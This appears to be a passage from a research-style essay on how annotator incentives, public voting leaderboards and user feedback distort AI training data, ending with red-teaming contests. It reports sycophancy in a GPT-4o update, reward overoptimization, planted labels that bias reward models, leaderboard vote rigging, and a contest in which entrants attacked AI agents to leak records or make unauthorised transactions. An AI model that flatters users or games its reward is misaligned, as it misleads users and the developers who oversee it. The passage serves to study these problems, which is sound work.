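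A worker can also do good work under someone else's name. AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers* investigates a trade in accounts on Outlier, a Scale-owned platform that sets pay by the worker's country. A person in Kenya who logs in through a European account can therefore earn more for the same task. Sellers supply the account along with a residential proxy, which makes the user appear to be at a home address in the right country. The account owner and the worker then split the wage. One seller advertised an account that supposedly paid $35 an hour. At the 40 percent share that AlgorithmWatch's reporters offered in a test advertisement, the worker would receive $14 an hour and the owner $21.

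The reporters did not confirm that this seller had a working account. They paid him $100, he demanded another $50, and they got nothing. Another trader said he got ten false accounts a day ready for work. He may have been boasting, but when he started opening one with a reporter's phone number, he got far enough that Outlier asked for photo identification. Several workers said they had used other people's accounts, and some sent screenshots. The trade is large enough to attract fraud of its own. Business Insider's *AI training is booming* found at least 100 Facebook groups offering real and fake accounts, about 40 of which were removed.

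Workers using traded accounts may still produce good labels. One Kenyan worker said he had experience in mathematics, chemistry and biology, and blamed suspensions on people who submitted poor work. He may be better at the job than the account's owner. But a developer who wants the preferences of people in Spain will instead get those of whoever is using the account, and the account's record of good work may reflect the work of someone who has since sold it.

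The trade also undermines schemes that compare annotators with one another. A man who said he managed a team in Kenya complained that Outlier had blocked 40 of his accounts. If one team controls that many, two apparently independent labels could come from teammates or even one person, and peer prediction would reward the team for agreeing with itself. He also said he couldn't work out what Outlier was detecting, so in his case leaving the bans unexplained did make evasion harder. Outlier told AlgorithmWatch that it verifies every contributor's identity and investigates suspicious accounts, but did not directly answer whether it could be certain who performed the tasks.

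### What vetting and review achieve

Buyers of human feedback have responded to these problems with stricter recruitment, higher pay and more review. There is fairly good evidence that recruitment matters. Xu and Malkin paid the same on Prolific and Mechanical Turk and required an approval rate above 98 percent on both, yet suspected ten times as much AI use on Mechanical Turk. The approval rate clearly wasn't enough to identify reliable workers. Xu and Malkin didn't assign people to platforms at random, so they can't say which of Prolific's practices made the difference.

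*Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026) compared the cost of having crowdworkers and carefully recruited students decide whether "they" referred to one person or several. The researchers discarded the work of 23 of the 41 crowdworkers but still had to pay for it. That raised the cost of 100 usable labels from $41 to $93, compared with $69 for the students. The students were right 81 percent of the time, compared with 69 percent for crowdworkers who described themselves as experts in English. With so few people, that gap could easily be due to chance. The researchers also calculated that 100 correct labels cost $60 from crowdworkers and $85 from students, but they left out the cost of the discarded work. Including it raises the crowdworkers' figure to about $136.

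Experiments by Ho and colleagues give some support for raising pay, provided that effort improves the results and people think poor work might cost them money. No comparable experiment shows what happens when an AI company raises a lawyer's rate from $200 an hour to $400. A higher rate could attract better lawyers even if it didn't make each one more careful. It would also attract more people who falsely claim to be lawyers, so the company would have to check qualifications more thoroughly. Former Scale contractors say the Google programme failed at these checks.

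Review has the least public evidence behind it. OpenAI's contractors review one another, Mercor removes people, and Scale says it filters spam, but none of them has published how many bad labels its reviewers catch or how many good ones they reject. A company could measure both by giving reviewers their own gold questions. It would mix labels of known origin into their queue, some from careful annotators and some from people told to rush or use a chatbot.

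## Public voting sites and feedback from ordinary users

Companies can also get judgements of model answers without paying for them, from public sites where anyone can compare two models, from volunteers, and from users who click thumbs up or thumbs down under a chatbot's answer. These people mostly lack the motives to rush and cheat that cause problems in paid annotation. But there are other incentives, some of which affect the companies that make the models.

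### How votes become a ranking

The best-known voting site is Chatbot Arena, which began at the University of California, Berkeley, in 2023, later became LMArena and is now called Arena. A visitor types a prompt, and two models chosen by the site answer side by side as "Model A" and "Model B". The visitor can continue the conversation before voting for one answer, declaring a tie or rejecting both as bad. The site reveals the models' names only after the vote, so nobody can judge a model by its reputation, as *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) points out.

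A simple count of wins would flatter a model that had met weak opponents. The site instead fits the Bradley-Terry formula, the one used to train reward models, to all the votes at once. It stretches the scores so that a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one:

P(A beats B) = 1/(1 + 10^(-(score of A - score of B)/400))

Google's Gemini 4 Carbon came first with 1527 points in the ranking of 23 November 2026, reported by 凤凰网, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 came seventh with 1503. According to the formula, voters would prefer Gemini's answer over Claude's 53 percent of the time. The models in seventh to tenth place were within two points of one another, so voters would be almost equally likely to prefer any of them. Even a great many votes can't establish differences this small. In September, 凤凰网 reported a margin of error of five points either way for a model with 27,189 votes, and four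 points for one with 72,099.

Willison (2025), in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena*, writes that people now evaluate billions of dollars of investment by Chatbot Arena scores. Model makers therefore compete for a place near the top, while visitors vote out of curiosity or to get an answer.

### How well visitors judge

Arena's front page offers free access to leading models, and after each vote visitors enjoy finding out which models wrote the answers. They get both rewards however they vote, so the rewards encourage people to vote more, but only weakly, since few people would vote hundreds of times just to see more names. Visitors also ask their own questions, so they often know better than a hired annotator what a useful answer would be.

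In *Chatbot Arena* (2024), Chiang, Zheng and colleagues reported that votes on the site they built were "in good agreement" with those of expert raters. They had about 240,000 votes at the time. This is encouraging, but the models of that time differed more obviously than today's leading models do, and careful people disagree most on close comparisons.

More recent evidence comes from Compar:IA, a similar site run by the French government. Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins a Vote?*, analysed 137,293 votes in which the visitor had picked a winner. Model A won 49.94 percent of the time, so few visitors can have been clicking on the same side out of habit. (Random clicking would leave no trace in this figure.)

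Presentation was associated with winning. After accounting for which models were competing and for the other features they measured, the researchers found that an increase of one standard deviation in an answer's bold text went with 11 percent higher odds of winning, and the same increase in the variety of its vocabulary with 16.8 percent higher odds. In an even contest, those increases would raise the chance of winning from 50 percent to about 53 and 54 percent, respectively. If the association with bold text holds for a model that uses it in every answer, it's worth about 18 points on Arena, nearly the gap between first and seventh place.

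Longer answers also tended to win, but they so often had more lists, headings and bold text that the researchers could not cleanly separate the effects of length and formatting. When they adjusted the ranking for formatting alone, one Mistral model fell from third to 24th. The full adjustment moved 36 of the 116 models by at least ten places.

Zilinskas and colleagues compared the original and adjusted rankings with outside benchmarks and did not find that the adjusted one measured ability any better. A longer answer may be more complete, and bold text may help people find what they need. The researchers therefore recommend publishing both rankings. Developers who use votes as training data have a harder problem, because a single label doesn't record how much of the preference was for the layout.

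Visitors' standards may also be changing. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* argues that they have risen, based on Arena votes about fixed versions of models, collected over many months. If so, a "both are bad" vote from 2026 may mean something different from one in 2023, even for the same answers. Choices between two answers should be affected less, since a stricter visitor is stricter with both.

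### How makers compete for rank

In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) accused Chatbot Arena of letting a few large companies test many private versions of a model and publish only the best score. They examined about two million contests between January 2024 and April 2025. They counted 27 private versions from Meta in the run-up to the release of Llama 4, ten from Google in the first three months of 2025, and none from academic labs. Most of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes on the site, and they disclose this.

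Testing many versions of a model can raise a developer's best score partly through luck. The researchers submitted two identical copies of a Cohere model, which scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097. LMArena, which runs the site, replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the identical copies' margins of error overlapped, so the gap was ordinary noise.

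They are right about the noise, but that doesn't answer the objection, because a company that can discard low scores benefits from noise. Each copy's score had a margin of error of about 20 points either way, so the typical error was about ten points. If a company tested 27 equally good versions with errors of that size, the luckiest would score about 20 points too high on average. An extra 20 points would have moved the seventh-placed model up to second in November 2026.

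The size of the advantage in practice is disputed. Singh and colleagues' simulation is a poor guide because they report its result inconsistently, once as a gain of about 100 points from ten versions and once as about 50 points from 20. LMArena objects that the result depends on how much the researchers assumed the versions would vary. It estimates an advantage of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking to nothing as new votes come in.

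The two sides also count different things. LMArena's 11 points come from luck alone, while Singh and colleagues also include the gain from finding a version that visitors really prefer. LMArena regards that extra gain as good, but it is less so if visitors prefer the version for its bold text rather than its accuracy.

The two sides also disagree about fairness. LMArena says its testing policy has been public since March 2024, any maker can submit private versions if there is capacity, and it tested nine for Cohere in early 2025. It promised that if a maker had tested more than ten versions in parallel, it would mark the released model's score as "provisional" until 2,000 new votes had arrived after release. That should remove most of the luck from the score, but it would not correct for a model designed around visitors' tastes.

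Model makers also get data from the site. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of it, while the makers of 83 models with downloadable weights together received less than a third. To test the data's effect, they trained a model on a fixed number of examples and varied the share that came from Arena. Raising that share from zero to 70 percent increased the model's win rate on ArenaHard, a test built from Arena prompts, from 23.5 to 49.9 percent, with limited benefit on other tasks. LMArena points out that ArenaHard has only 500 prompts and uses an AI judge, so the result doesn't establish a similar gain among human voters. It does suggest that a maker can make its model much better at the kind of thing people ask on Arena without making it much better in general.

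Arena now has a commercial stake too, as Cohere's researchers did when they criticised a site that ranked their employer. It sells detailed analyses of its visitors' judgements to companies whose models it ranks. This service had reached $100 million in annualised revenue by June 2026, according to Constantin (2026), in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses, just became a 100 million dollar business*. Visitors had by then submitted more than 10 million evaluations.

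### How many dishonest votes would move a ranking

A voter who wants to help one model has to work out which answer came from it. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) found that voters could do this with more than 95 percent accuracy, so hiding the models' names gives limited protection. The researchers then simulated dishonest voting on past Arena data. Moving one of the top five models by a single place took between 163 and 3,125 votes, and moving the fifth-placed model to first took 3,127. Because that model appears in only a few contests, casting those 3,127 votes would have required about 206,000 visits to the voting page.

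*Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (Min, Pang and colleagues, 2025) presents more efficient strategies, some of which could improve a model's rank with only hundreds of votes. In their simulations, 20,000 dishonest votes raised a model by about ten places out of 129. Neither team cast dishonest votes on the real site, and in early 2025 its operators knew of no attempt to manipulate the ranking.

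The defences mostly make cheating harder. The site already used bot detection and limits on how often people could vote, and was adding logins and CAPTCHAs, puzzles meant to block automated visitors. It can also look for people whose votes differ suspiciously from everyone else's, though a cheat can hide by voting normally some of the time. Min and colleagues tried discarding votes that went strongly against the expected result. Their strictest filter cut the model's rise in the rankings from about ten places to six or seven. Such a filter also discards honest votes. If visitors prefer one model 75 percent of the time, it would discard the quarter of votes sincerely cast for the other.

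A few votes can change a close ranking even when every voter is honest. Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, found that removing two of 57,477 votes changed the top model. They had searched for the most influential votes, so this is a worst case, and it reflects a near tie for first place more than the quality of the votes. Rankings from MT-bench, a smaller set of comparisons, were steadier, which the researchers attribute to its expert annotators and carefully written prompts.

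### Volunteers with a leaderboard

OpenAssistant, an open project to build a chatbot, asked volunteers to write prompts, play the part of the assistant, and rate and rank one another's messages. A leaderboard showed who had contributed most. *OpenAssistant Conversations* (Köpf, Kilcher and colleagues, 2023) reports that more than 13,500 volunteers produced 161,443 messages in 35 languages, along with 461,292 quality ratings.

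Volunteers averaged about 12 messages and 34 ratings each, but these averages are misleading because some did far more than others. The researchers warn that the most active contributors' values and interests are overrepresented. Most of the volunteers who answered a survey were young men. To maintain quality, the researchers relied on written guidelines and on volunteers reviewing one another's work, but they cautioned that these checks might have missed some unsafe messages.

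A contribution leaderboard encourages this kind of imbalance, since it gives the most enthusiastic contributors a reason to do even more. But the project had no comparison group without a leaderboard, and volunteer projects usually depend on a few enthusiasts anyway.

### One-click feedback and the flattering GPT-4o

The simplest feedback is the thumbs-up or thumbs-down under a chatbot's answer. It takes one click and earns the user nothing, so users have little reason to cheat. It can still mislead a developer, as OpenAI discovered in April 2025.

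On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and three days later it began withdrawing the update. The new version flattered users and agreed with them too readily, a fault known as sycophancy. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explained that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believed that the update's changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It also believed that user feedback had probably made the sycophancy worse, because people sometimes favour agreeable answers.

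Before the release, a few expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but it did well in OpenAI's standard tests and in a trial with a small number of users. The company had no specific test for sycophancy, and it went ahead with the release. The trial was a poor check for sycophancy because people who reward flattery with a thumbs-up are also likely to enjoy it in a trial.

OpenAI changed several things at once and published no figures for the effect of each, so its account is good evidence that thumbs-up data contributed, but it doesn't show how much. Gamification was not to blame, since there were no points or prizes and, as far as anyone knows, the clicks were honest. People were reporting what they liked in the moment, and a preference shared by so many doesn't average out when a reward model is trained on it.

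### Inferring who is paying attention

ChatGPT also sometimes shows users two answers and asks which they prefer. Some users read both, and others click on either one just to continue. Gold questions can't be used to tell these users apart, because users write their own prompts and nobody has prepared the right answers. Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, suggest generating the two answers with different models, one known to be stronger. A user who reads carefully should choose the stronger model's answer more often than one who clicks at random.

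They express this as

P(user chooses the stronger model) = 1/2 + η × (μ - 1/2)

where μ is how often attentive people prefer the stronger model, and η is the user's attentiveness, from 0 for random clicking to 1 for full attention. For one pair of models that Cai and Li tried, μ was 0.74. A fully attentive user would therefore choose the stronger model 74 percent of the time, and a user with an η of 0.5 would do so 62 percent of the time. Over 50 choices, that is 37 against 31 on average. Chance alone commonly shifts such counts by three or four, so the method needs a fairly long history for each user.

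An algorithm estimates how attentiveness varies across all users, uses that distribution to estimate each user's attentiveness (η), and repeats both steps until the estimates stabilize. The developer then removes the least attentive users and trains on feedback from the rest.

Cai and Li tested this on 400 simulated users who made up to 50 choices each. A reward model made the attentive choices, and a coin toss made the careless ones. They trained a small Qwen model with DPO, once on all the labels and once without those from the least attentive fifth of users. Filtering raised the model's win rate against the version without DPO from 63 to 67 percent in one test and from 58 to 64 percent in another, but the gain in other tests was sometimes only one percentage point. Filtering made no difference when both answers in a choice came from the same model, as the formula predicts.

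These results show that the method can find random clickers when random clicking is the only fault. The same reward model that stood in for attentive users also judged the trained models, so nothing in the experiment could reveal a bias they shared. Real users have other habits, and the formula considers only how often they side with the stronger model:

| User, when μ is 0.74 | Chooses the stronger model | Estimated attentiveness |
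|---|---|---|
| Reads carefully, with typical preferences | 74% | 1 |
| Clicks at random | 50% | 0 |
| Always picks the longer answer, if the stronger model's is longer 80% of the time | 80% | 1 |
| Reads carefully, but likes the weaker model's brief style | 45% | 0 |

The filter would keep the person who never reads and drop the one who does. It could also penalise users whose questions both models answer equally well. Cai and Li acknowledge that differences in μ between users can make the estimates ambiguous, and suggest grouping people by topic. Grouping wouldn't help with style, because a preference for the stronger model's style looks the same as attention. If the stronger model were also more flattering, the users who most enjoyed flattery would count as the most reliable.

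Cai and Li suggest that developers could eventually award points or badges for attentive feedback. In practice, the points would go to users who picked the stronger model. Users who noticed this could earn points by learning to recognise that model's style, without reading either answer for its content.

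## How distorted labels change the trained model

A developer can tolerate many careless labels if the mistakes point in different directions, but far fewer if they all point the same way. An incentive to rush can produce either kind of mistake, since a hurried annotator might click at random or use a shortcut such as picking the longer answer. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) calls the first kind random error and the second systematic error, and warns that either can distort later results even when accuracy and agreement are high.

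### Random clicks and a shared shortcut

Suppose honest annotators prefer the shorter of two answers 60 percent of the time, and then 20 percent of the workforce stops reading. If those people click at random, half of their votes go to the shorter answer, and its overall share is

0.8 × 0.60 + 0.2 × 0.50 = 0.58

If they always choose the longer answer instead, the share is

0.8 × 0.60 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.48

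Just as many people have stopped reading in both cases, but only the second group reverses the order. Running the Bradley-Terry formula backwards turns a share p into a reward difference, ln(p/(1 - p)), which is what a reward model would learn from these votes:

| Annotators | Votes for the shorter answer | Reward difference | Chance that it wins a majority of 100 votes | Of 1,000 votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
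| All honest | 60% | 0.41 | 97% | Over 99.9% |
| 20% click at random | 58% | 0.32 | 94% | Over 99.9% |
| 20% always choose the longer answer | 48% | -0.08 | 31% | 10% |

More votes make up for random clicks, which reduce the shorter answer's lead over an even split from ten percentage points to eight. The developer needs about 56 percent more votes to measure the smaller lead as precisely. With the shared shortcut, more votes make the developer more confident in the wrong order, and at 10,000 votes the shorter answer would almost never win. The order reverses once more than one in six annotators takes the shortcut.

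Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, give the general rule as p + fδ, where f is the share of labels affected and δ is how far those labels shift. Here f is 0.2 and δ is -0.6, which lowers 60 percent to 48. The size of this change doesn't depend on the number of labels. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk also point out that people who work under the same conditions don't provide fully independent evidence. They calculate that 1,000 raters in groups of 200, with a modest correlation of 0.1 within each group, provide about as much evidence as 48 independent raters.

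Random errors still do some damage. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) randomly swapped the chosen and rejected answers in part of a public preference dataset and trained reward models on the result. Swapping 16 percent of the labels halved one model's average score gap between chosen and rejected answers, while it took 33 percent to do the same to a larger model. Since a random clicker is right half the time, those figures correspond to about a third and two thirds of annotators clicking at random. With half the labels swapped, the data held no information about quality, but scores still rose with answer length. The correlation was 0.39, compared with 0.16 (on a slightly different measure) for clean labels. A reward model that learns nothing useful from its labels may still favor longer answers.

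Extra labels also improve a model less than one might hope. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) used a large reward model in place of human judges, so that they knew the "true" score of every answer. They then trained smaller reward models on between 600 and 300,000 of its comparisons. The best improvement they could achieve grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. In the simplest version of that formula, going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons yields only about 40 percent more improvement. The pattern held when random noise changed 33.6 percent of the labels, but they did not test a shared bias. Game elements have increased the number of labels more reliably than their accuracy, and on this evidence more labels help little when a developer already has plenty.

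### How training magnifies a small tilt

Errors in the reward model matter more once training starts, because each update makes high-scoring answers more likely whether or not they deserve the score. At first, quality usually rises with the score, but with enough training the score keeps rising while quality stalls or falls. Gao, Schulman and Hilton called this overoptimization in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), and measured it using a "gold" reward model in place of people. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes a similar decline under DPO, so training without a separate reward model doesn't avoid the problem.

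The running example shows how training can amplify a small distortion in the labels. In an idealised version of this training, a reward difference d multiplies the odds of one answer over the other by exp(d/λ), where λ is the strength of the penalty for drifting from the original model. Take λ = 0.1 and a model that originally wrote the short and long answers equally often. After training on honest labels alone, it would write the short answer 98 percent of the time. Adding the random clickers would reduce that to 96 percent, and adding the people who always pick the longer answer instead would reduce it to 31 percent. This second group lowers the short answer's share of the votes by 12 points, but its share of the model's answers by 67 points. Training exaggerates honest preferences as well, since 40 percent of the honest annotators wanted the longer answer but a model trained on their labels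 would write it only 2 percent of the time.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, studied this effect when a user suggests a wrong answer to a factual question. For each question, they had a model write 64 replies that agreed with the mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them all with public reward models. The agreeing replies scored higher on average on roughly 30 to 40 percent of prompts. The researchers then tested best-of-N selection, in which a model writes N replies and the developer keeps the highest-scoring one. Raising N increased agreement with the mistake on prompts where the reward favoured agreement and reduced it on the others. The selection method was the same throughout, so the direction of the change depended on which replies the reward model overrated.

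Annotators can side with the user in most comparisons and still produce a reward that favours correction. In their theory, the direction of the reward under weak training depends on the average log-odds, ln(p/(1 - p)), across pairs of agreeing and correcting replies, where p is the probability that annotators prefer the agreeing reply. Suppose annotators favour the agreeing reply by 55 to 45 in nine pairs, but favour the correction by 99 to 1 in a tenth, where agreeing would be dangerous. The nine pairs contribute 0.20 each and the tenth contributes -4.60, so the average is -0.28 and the reward favours correction. A few strong preferences can therefore outweigh many weak ones, provided that annotators read closely enough to form them.

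Shapira and colleagues also conjecture that the bias is stronger when the person who wrote the prompt judges the replies, because that person may believe the mistake. Arena visitors and ChatGPT users who rate answers are both judging replies to their own prompts. The flattering GPT-4o update fits the conjecture but was not designed to test it.

In *BA-DPO*, Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026) added a bias of known size to the labels and measured its effect on the trained model. They signed every answer in a dataset with a first name and simulated 60 annotators. Given two otherwise equal answers, the average annotator would choose the one signed with a woman's name about 73 percent of the time. The original model used women's and men's names equally often, but after DPO training it used women's names 96 percent of the time. In a second test, with a bias towards names coded as Black, the model's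 use of those names rose from 52 to 99 percent, even though a third of the annotators had the opposite bias.

They also used DPO to train models on existing labels from 227 real annotators. This made answers 96 tokens (word fragments) longer in a small model and 68 longer in a larger one, though some of the extra length may have been useful. The annotators favoured Markdown formatting, such as headings and bold text, about as strongly as they favoured length, yet training barely changed how often the models used it. The strength of a bias in the labels is therefore a poor predictor of how much training will magnify it.

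### Deliberate mislabelling

Very few labels can create a strong bias if they are consistent. *From Lists to Emojis* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) started with about 71,600 preference pairs. When two answers differed only in whether they contained a list, a reward model trained on this data chose the list 51 percent of the time. Adding about 500 pairs that favoured lists, equal to 0.7 percent of the data, raised this to 77.5 percent. The same share of labels favouring bold text raised the preference for bold from 57.5 to 88 percent. Language models trained with the altered reward models used these formats more than the original model did, but so did one trained with the unaltered reward model.

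This was close to a worst case because the researchers had removed every pair containing the formats from their starting data, so no honest labels contradicted the planted ones. In an ordinary dataset, 500 planted labels would be mixed in with thousands of real judgements about lists.

Sabotage with no consistent target does less harm than a campaign for one particular feature. If the 20 percent of annotators in the running example reversed every honest choice, much as one OpenAI contractor claimed to do, the shorter answer would still win 56 percent of the votes. But a campaign leaves a pattern that a developer can look for.

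### Filtering out inconsistent annotators

Developers can try to remove unreliable annotators before training. *Position* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) argues that many labels don't record real preferences. The researchers looked for annotators who contradicted themselves. One person rated the same exchange, a "Hello" and an offer of help, three times, at 10, 50 and 100 out of 100. Another gave harm scores of 100 and 0 to two wordings of the same dangerous request about a nuclear reactor.

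Removing highly inconsistent annotators flipped the majority judgement of whether a prompt was harmful for 18.6 percent of prompts. The less consistent half of annotators had rated harm about 13 points lower, on a 100-point scale, than the more consistent half. (The paper's abstract presents the 13 points as the effect of filtering, but dropping one of two equal halves would move the average by only half that gap.)

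Some of what such a filter removes does look like noise. The researchers examined 44 cases in which someone had rated identical content at least 15 points apart. They judged that 25 reflected no real preference, 14 a preference made up on the spot, and only one a genuine but unsettled view. The sample was small and the classifications were the researchers' own, though the "Hello" example is hard to explain any other way.

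But if inconsistency were only noise, the two halves should have given similar average ratings. Perhaps inattentive people tend to give low harm scores. Or the measure may favour strict raters. Someone who scores nearly everything between 90 and 100 can't contradict themselves by 15 points, whereas someone who uses the middle of the scale easily can. The filter would then remove people with moderate views along with the careless ones.

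Ghafouri and colleagues found that demographics, ideology and psychological measures barely predicted who was inconsistent. This is some reassurance that filtering doesn't exclude a recognisable group, but people can hold a minority view without belonging to such a group. They acknowledge that it is still unknown whether filtering improves the reward model.

Repeating items and removing only raters who contradict themselves seems safer than removing those who disagree with the majority. Ratings of 10 and then 90 for the same prompt give the developer very little information, but a rater who calls it harmless both times probably means it.

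### Tools, instructions and working conditions

Better working methods can improve labels before any filtering. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) had the same annotators check three similar sets of preference pairs with different amounts of help. They added each set to the training data of a reward model that had averaged 71.0 across several benchmarks.

| What annotators had | Gain in average score |
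|---|---|
| The conversation and the two answers | 0.4 |
| Also AI-written notes on the task and on what a good answer needs | 1.1 |
| The full protocol, with search engines, AI assistants and rules for checking facts and code | 3.2 |

Before the comparison, reward models trained on the three sets had differed by up to 0.6 points. The 0.4-point gain could therefore be due to chance, but the 3.2-point gain is too large for that. Several of the benchmarks test correctness, where a search engine is most useful, so the protocol might help less with matters of taste.

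The researchers didn't vary pay or add game elements, but rewards for volume would discourage annotators from taking the time to look things up. In another experiment, Liu, Zeng and colleagues found that adding 12 million unchecked pairs didn't improve on the reward model they had started with.

Distressing work might also bias labels. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suggest that people under sustained strain may come to prefer answers that offer immediate comfort and validation. If many raters worked under the same strain, their labels would shift in the same direction, and the reward model would learn that preference.

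Their paper proposes an audit of this idea but doesn't test it. Its figures are illustrative, and they have not run the pilot study they describe, which would compare three training stages of one open model on 200 prompts. Even a successful pilot would show only that their measures can detect differences in emotional style, not that raters' distress caused those differences. Testing their most direct prediction, that the preference grows with exposure to distressing content, requires records that companies keep private. Organisers of labelling contests have similar records of who labelled what and when, and could check whether choices drift as a deadline approaches.

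### Repairing labels after collection

Noise-robust training assumes that a certain share of labels, ε, is the wrong way round, and subtracts their expected effect. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a version for DPO that in effect replaces the observed share of votes, q, with

(q - ε)/(1 - 2ε)

If 20 percent of annotators click at random, about one label in ten is reversed, so ε is 0.1. Correcting the observed 58 percent for this gives (0.58 − 0.10)/0.80, or 60 percent, which is the honest share. But applying the same correction to the 48 percent caused by the shared shortcut gives 47.5 percent, slightly further from the honest share.

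Tests of these methods often make the same assumption. The experiments in *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences* (2026) reverse up to 40 percent of labels at random, as do the handwritten-digit experiments in *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (2025). Good results on such tests are no evidence that a method can handle a shared bias.

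Weighting some annotators more than others helps only when their errors differ. In tests by Ferrara and colleagues, a method that reweighted groups of annotators removed 4 to 18 percent of the planted shift towards certain names. Their own method estimates how strongly each annotator leans towards a feature the developer has named, such as length, and gives less weight to votes that this lean would explain. It removed 81 to 95 percent of the planted shift. With real annotators, it removed about half of the added length.

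Developers can't tell from votes alone how much of a preference shared by annotators is bias. Suppose three annotators favour longer answers with strengths of 0.5, 1 and 1.5. Their votes would be the same whether those strengths were entirely bias, or longer answers deserved a bonus of 1 and the annotators' biases were -0.5, 0 and 0.5. Ferrara and colleagues prove that votes establish only the differences between annotators. By default, their method keeps the favoured feature about as common as it was in the original model, and the developer has to decide whether that level is right.

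The developer also has to anticipate which features need correcting. An older correction aimed only at length cut answers to 138 tokens at its published strength, but it raised the share of answers with Markdown to 70 percent, from 62 percent under ordinary DPO. The labels' influence had apparently shifted from length to formatting.

Relabelling by trusted experts can reveal a bias that the original voters share. In the running example, 200 honest votes on similar pairs would favour the shorter answer about 60 percent of the time, give or take seven points. That would be enough to show that the 48 percent figure is wrong, which another million votes from the original workforce would not do. Ferrara and colleagues suggest using a small set of trusted judgements in this way to estimate the shared part of a bias.

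The Skywork project provides the nearest large-scale evidence. Its researchers reversed the labels that their checks had rejected and added them back to the training data, and the average score of their best reward model rose from 85.8 to 88.6. AI did most of the checking, guided by examples that people had verified, so the result is stronger evidence for correcting labels than for hiring experts to correct them.

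### The missing experiment on gamified labels

None of these studies gave annotators points, badges or a leaderboard and then measured the behaviour of a model trained on their labels. The labelling experiments mostly did not train a model, and the training experiments used simulated, planted or existing labels. So it is only an inference, though a reasonable one, that a model would also learn a shortcut that a game teaches its players.

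A developer could test this by randomly assigning annotators to flat pay or a leaderboard, having both groups judge the same pairs, and training identical models on the two sets of labels. Training on equal numbers of labels would isolate the effect of label quality. Training on all the labels each group produced for the same budget would show whether the extra labels from the leaderboard group made up for any loss in quality. Comparing the models' answers on accuracy, length and flattery would show which of the annotators' habits had carried over.

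## Red-teaming contests as a source of safety data

Red teaming suits a contest better than ordinary labelling does, because organisers can usually check whether an attempt succeeded. If an entrant claims to have made a shopping assistant place a forbidden order, the organisers can look for the order. They can therefore reward correctness, which they can rarely do with preference labels.

Uneven effort is also less of a problem for developers in red-teaming contests than in preference labelling. A few very active annotators can skew a reward model towards their own taste, but whether a fault is real doesn't depend on who finds it. Leaderboards are good at producing obsessive effort, but it is harder to design a score that rewards finding many different faults rather than submitting the same one repeatedly.

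### One contest, from rules to data

Gray Swan, an AI security company, runs contests on the Gray Swan Arena, a site separate from the voting site Arena. For a month in spring 2025, entrants attacked AI agents, which are models that can use tools such as email or a payment system. The contest used simulated tools. Gray Swan's *Agent Red Teaming* gives the rules. Each agent ran on one of 22 models, whose names the organisers hid. Entrants tried to make the agents misbehave in specified ways, such as revealing confidential records or making an unauthorised transaction. New targets appeared every week, 44 in all.

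AI judges gave an instant verdict on each entry. Entrants who disagreed could appeal to human experts at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that was the contest's main sponsor. Entrants had to write their attacks by hand and keep them secret until 30 days after the contest ended.

A success counted once for each combination of entrant, model and target. The organisers divided the $171,800 in prize money like this:

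| Prize money | What earned it |
|---|---|
| $86,000 | A high rank by number of successes, with speed breaking ties |
| $45,000 | A share for each success |
| $25,800 | Being the first to break a model on every target in a weekly wave |
| $10,000 | Finding harmless requests that models wrongly refused |
| $5,000 | Being one of the first 50 newcomers to achieve a success |

The prize for wrongly refused requests is a sensible addition. Training a model only on successful attacks may teach it to refuse anything that looks similar, and these entries supply examples of requests it should have answered.

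Almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts, more than 62,000 of which succeeded, according to the organisers' paper, *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025). Gray Swan (2025) lists cash prizes for 161 people, with the top ten taking about $53,700, or 31 percent of the money. The top five all finished with 924 successes, and only speed separated them. They had probably broken nearly everything available to them, since there were only 968 combinations of model and target and two of the models were added late. The fourth-placed entrant earned the most, $9,262 compared with the winner's $7,332, because the other prizes were worth more than those for the top places in the ranking.

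The organisers then checked the successful attacks with a stricter AI judge and sampled up to five for each combination of model and target. This left 4,700 attacks, which they keep as a private test for new models. They ran the test on 19 models, most of which misbehaved on nearly every target within 10 to 100 attacks. The sponsoring companies received the full set of attacks to build their own tests. Only about one in 13 successful attacks went into the organisers' test, so the prizes paid for far more successes than such a test needs.

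### Who finds the faults

An earlier contest took place at the DEF CON hacker convention in 2023. Business Wire's *More Than 2,200 Participants Exchange More Than 165,000 Messages* reports that SeedAI, AI Village and Humane Intelligence invited the public to test models from eight developers on a platform built by Scale AI. *Defcon Contest Highlights AI Security* reports that contestants had 50 minutes for 21 tasks and that winners received a graphics card. Anyone who tried every task had, on average, less than two and a half minutes for each.

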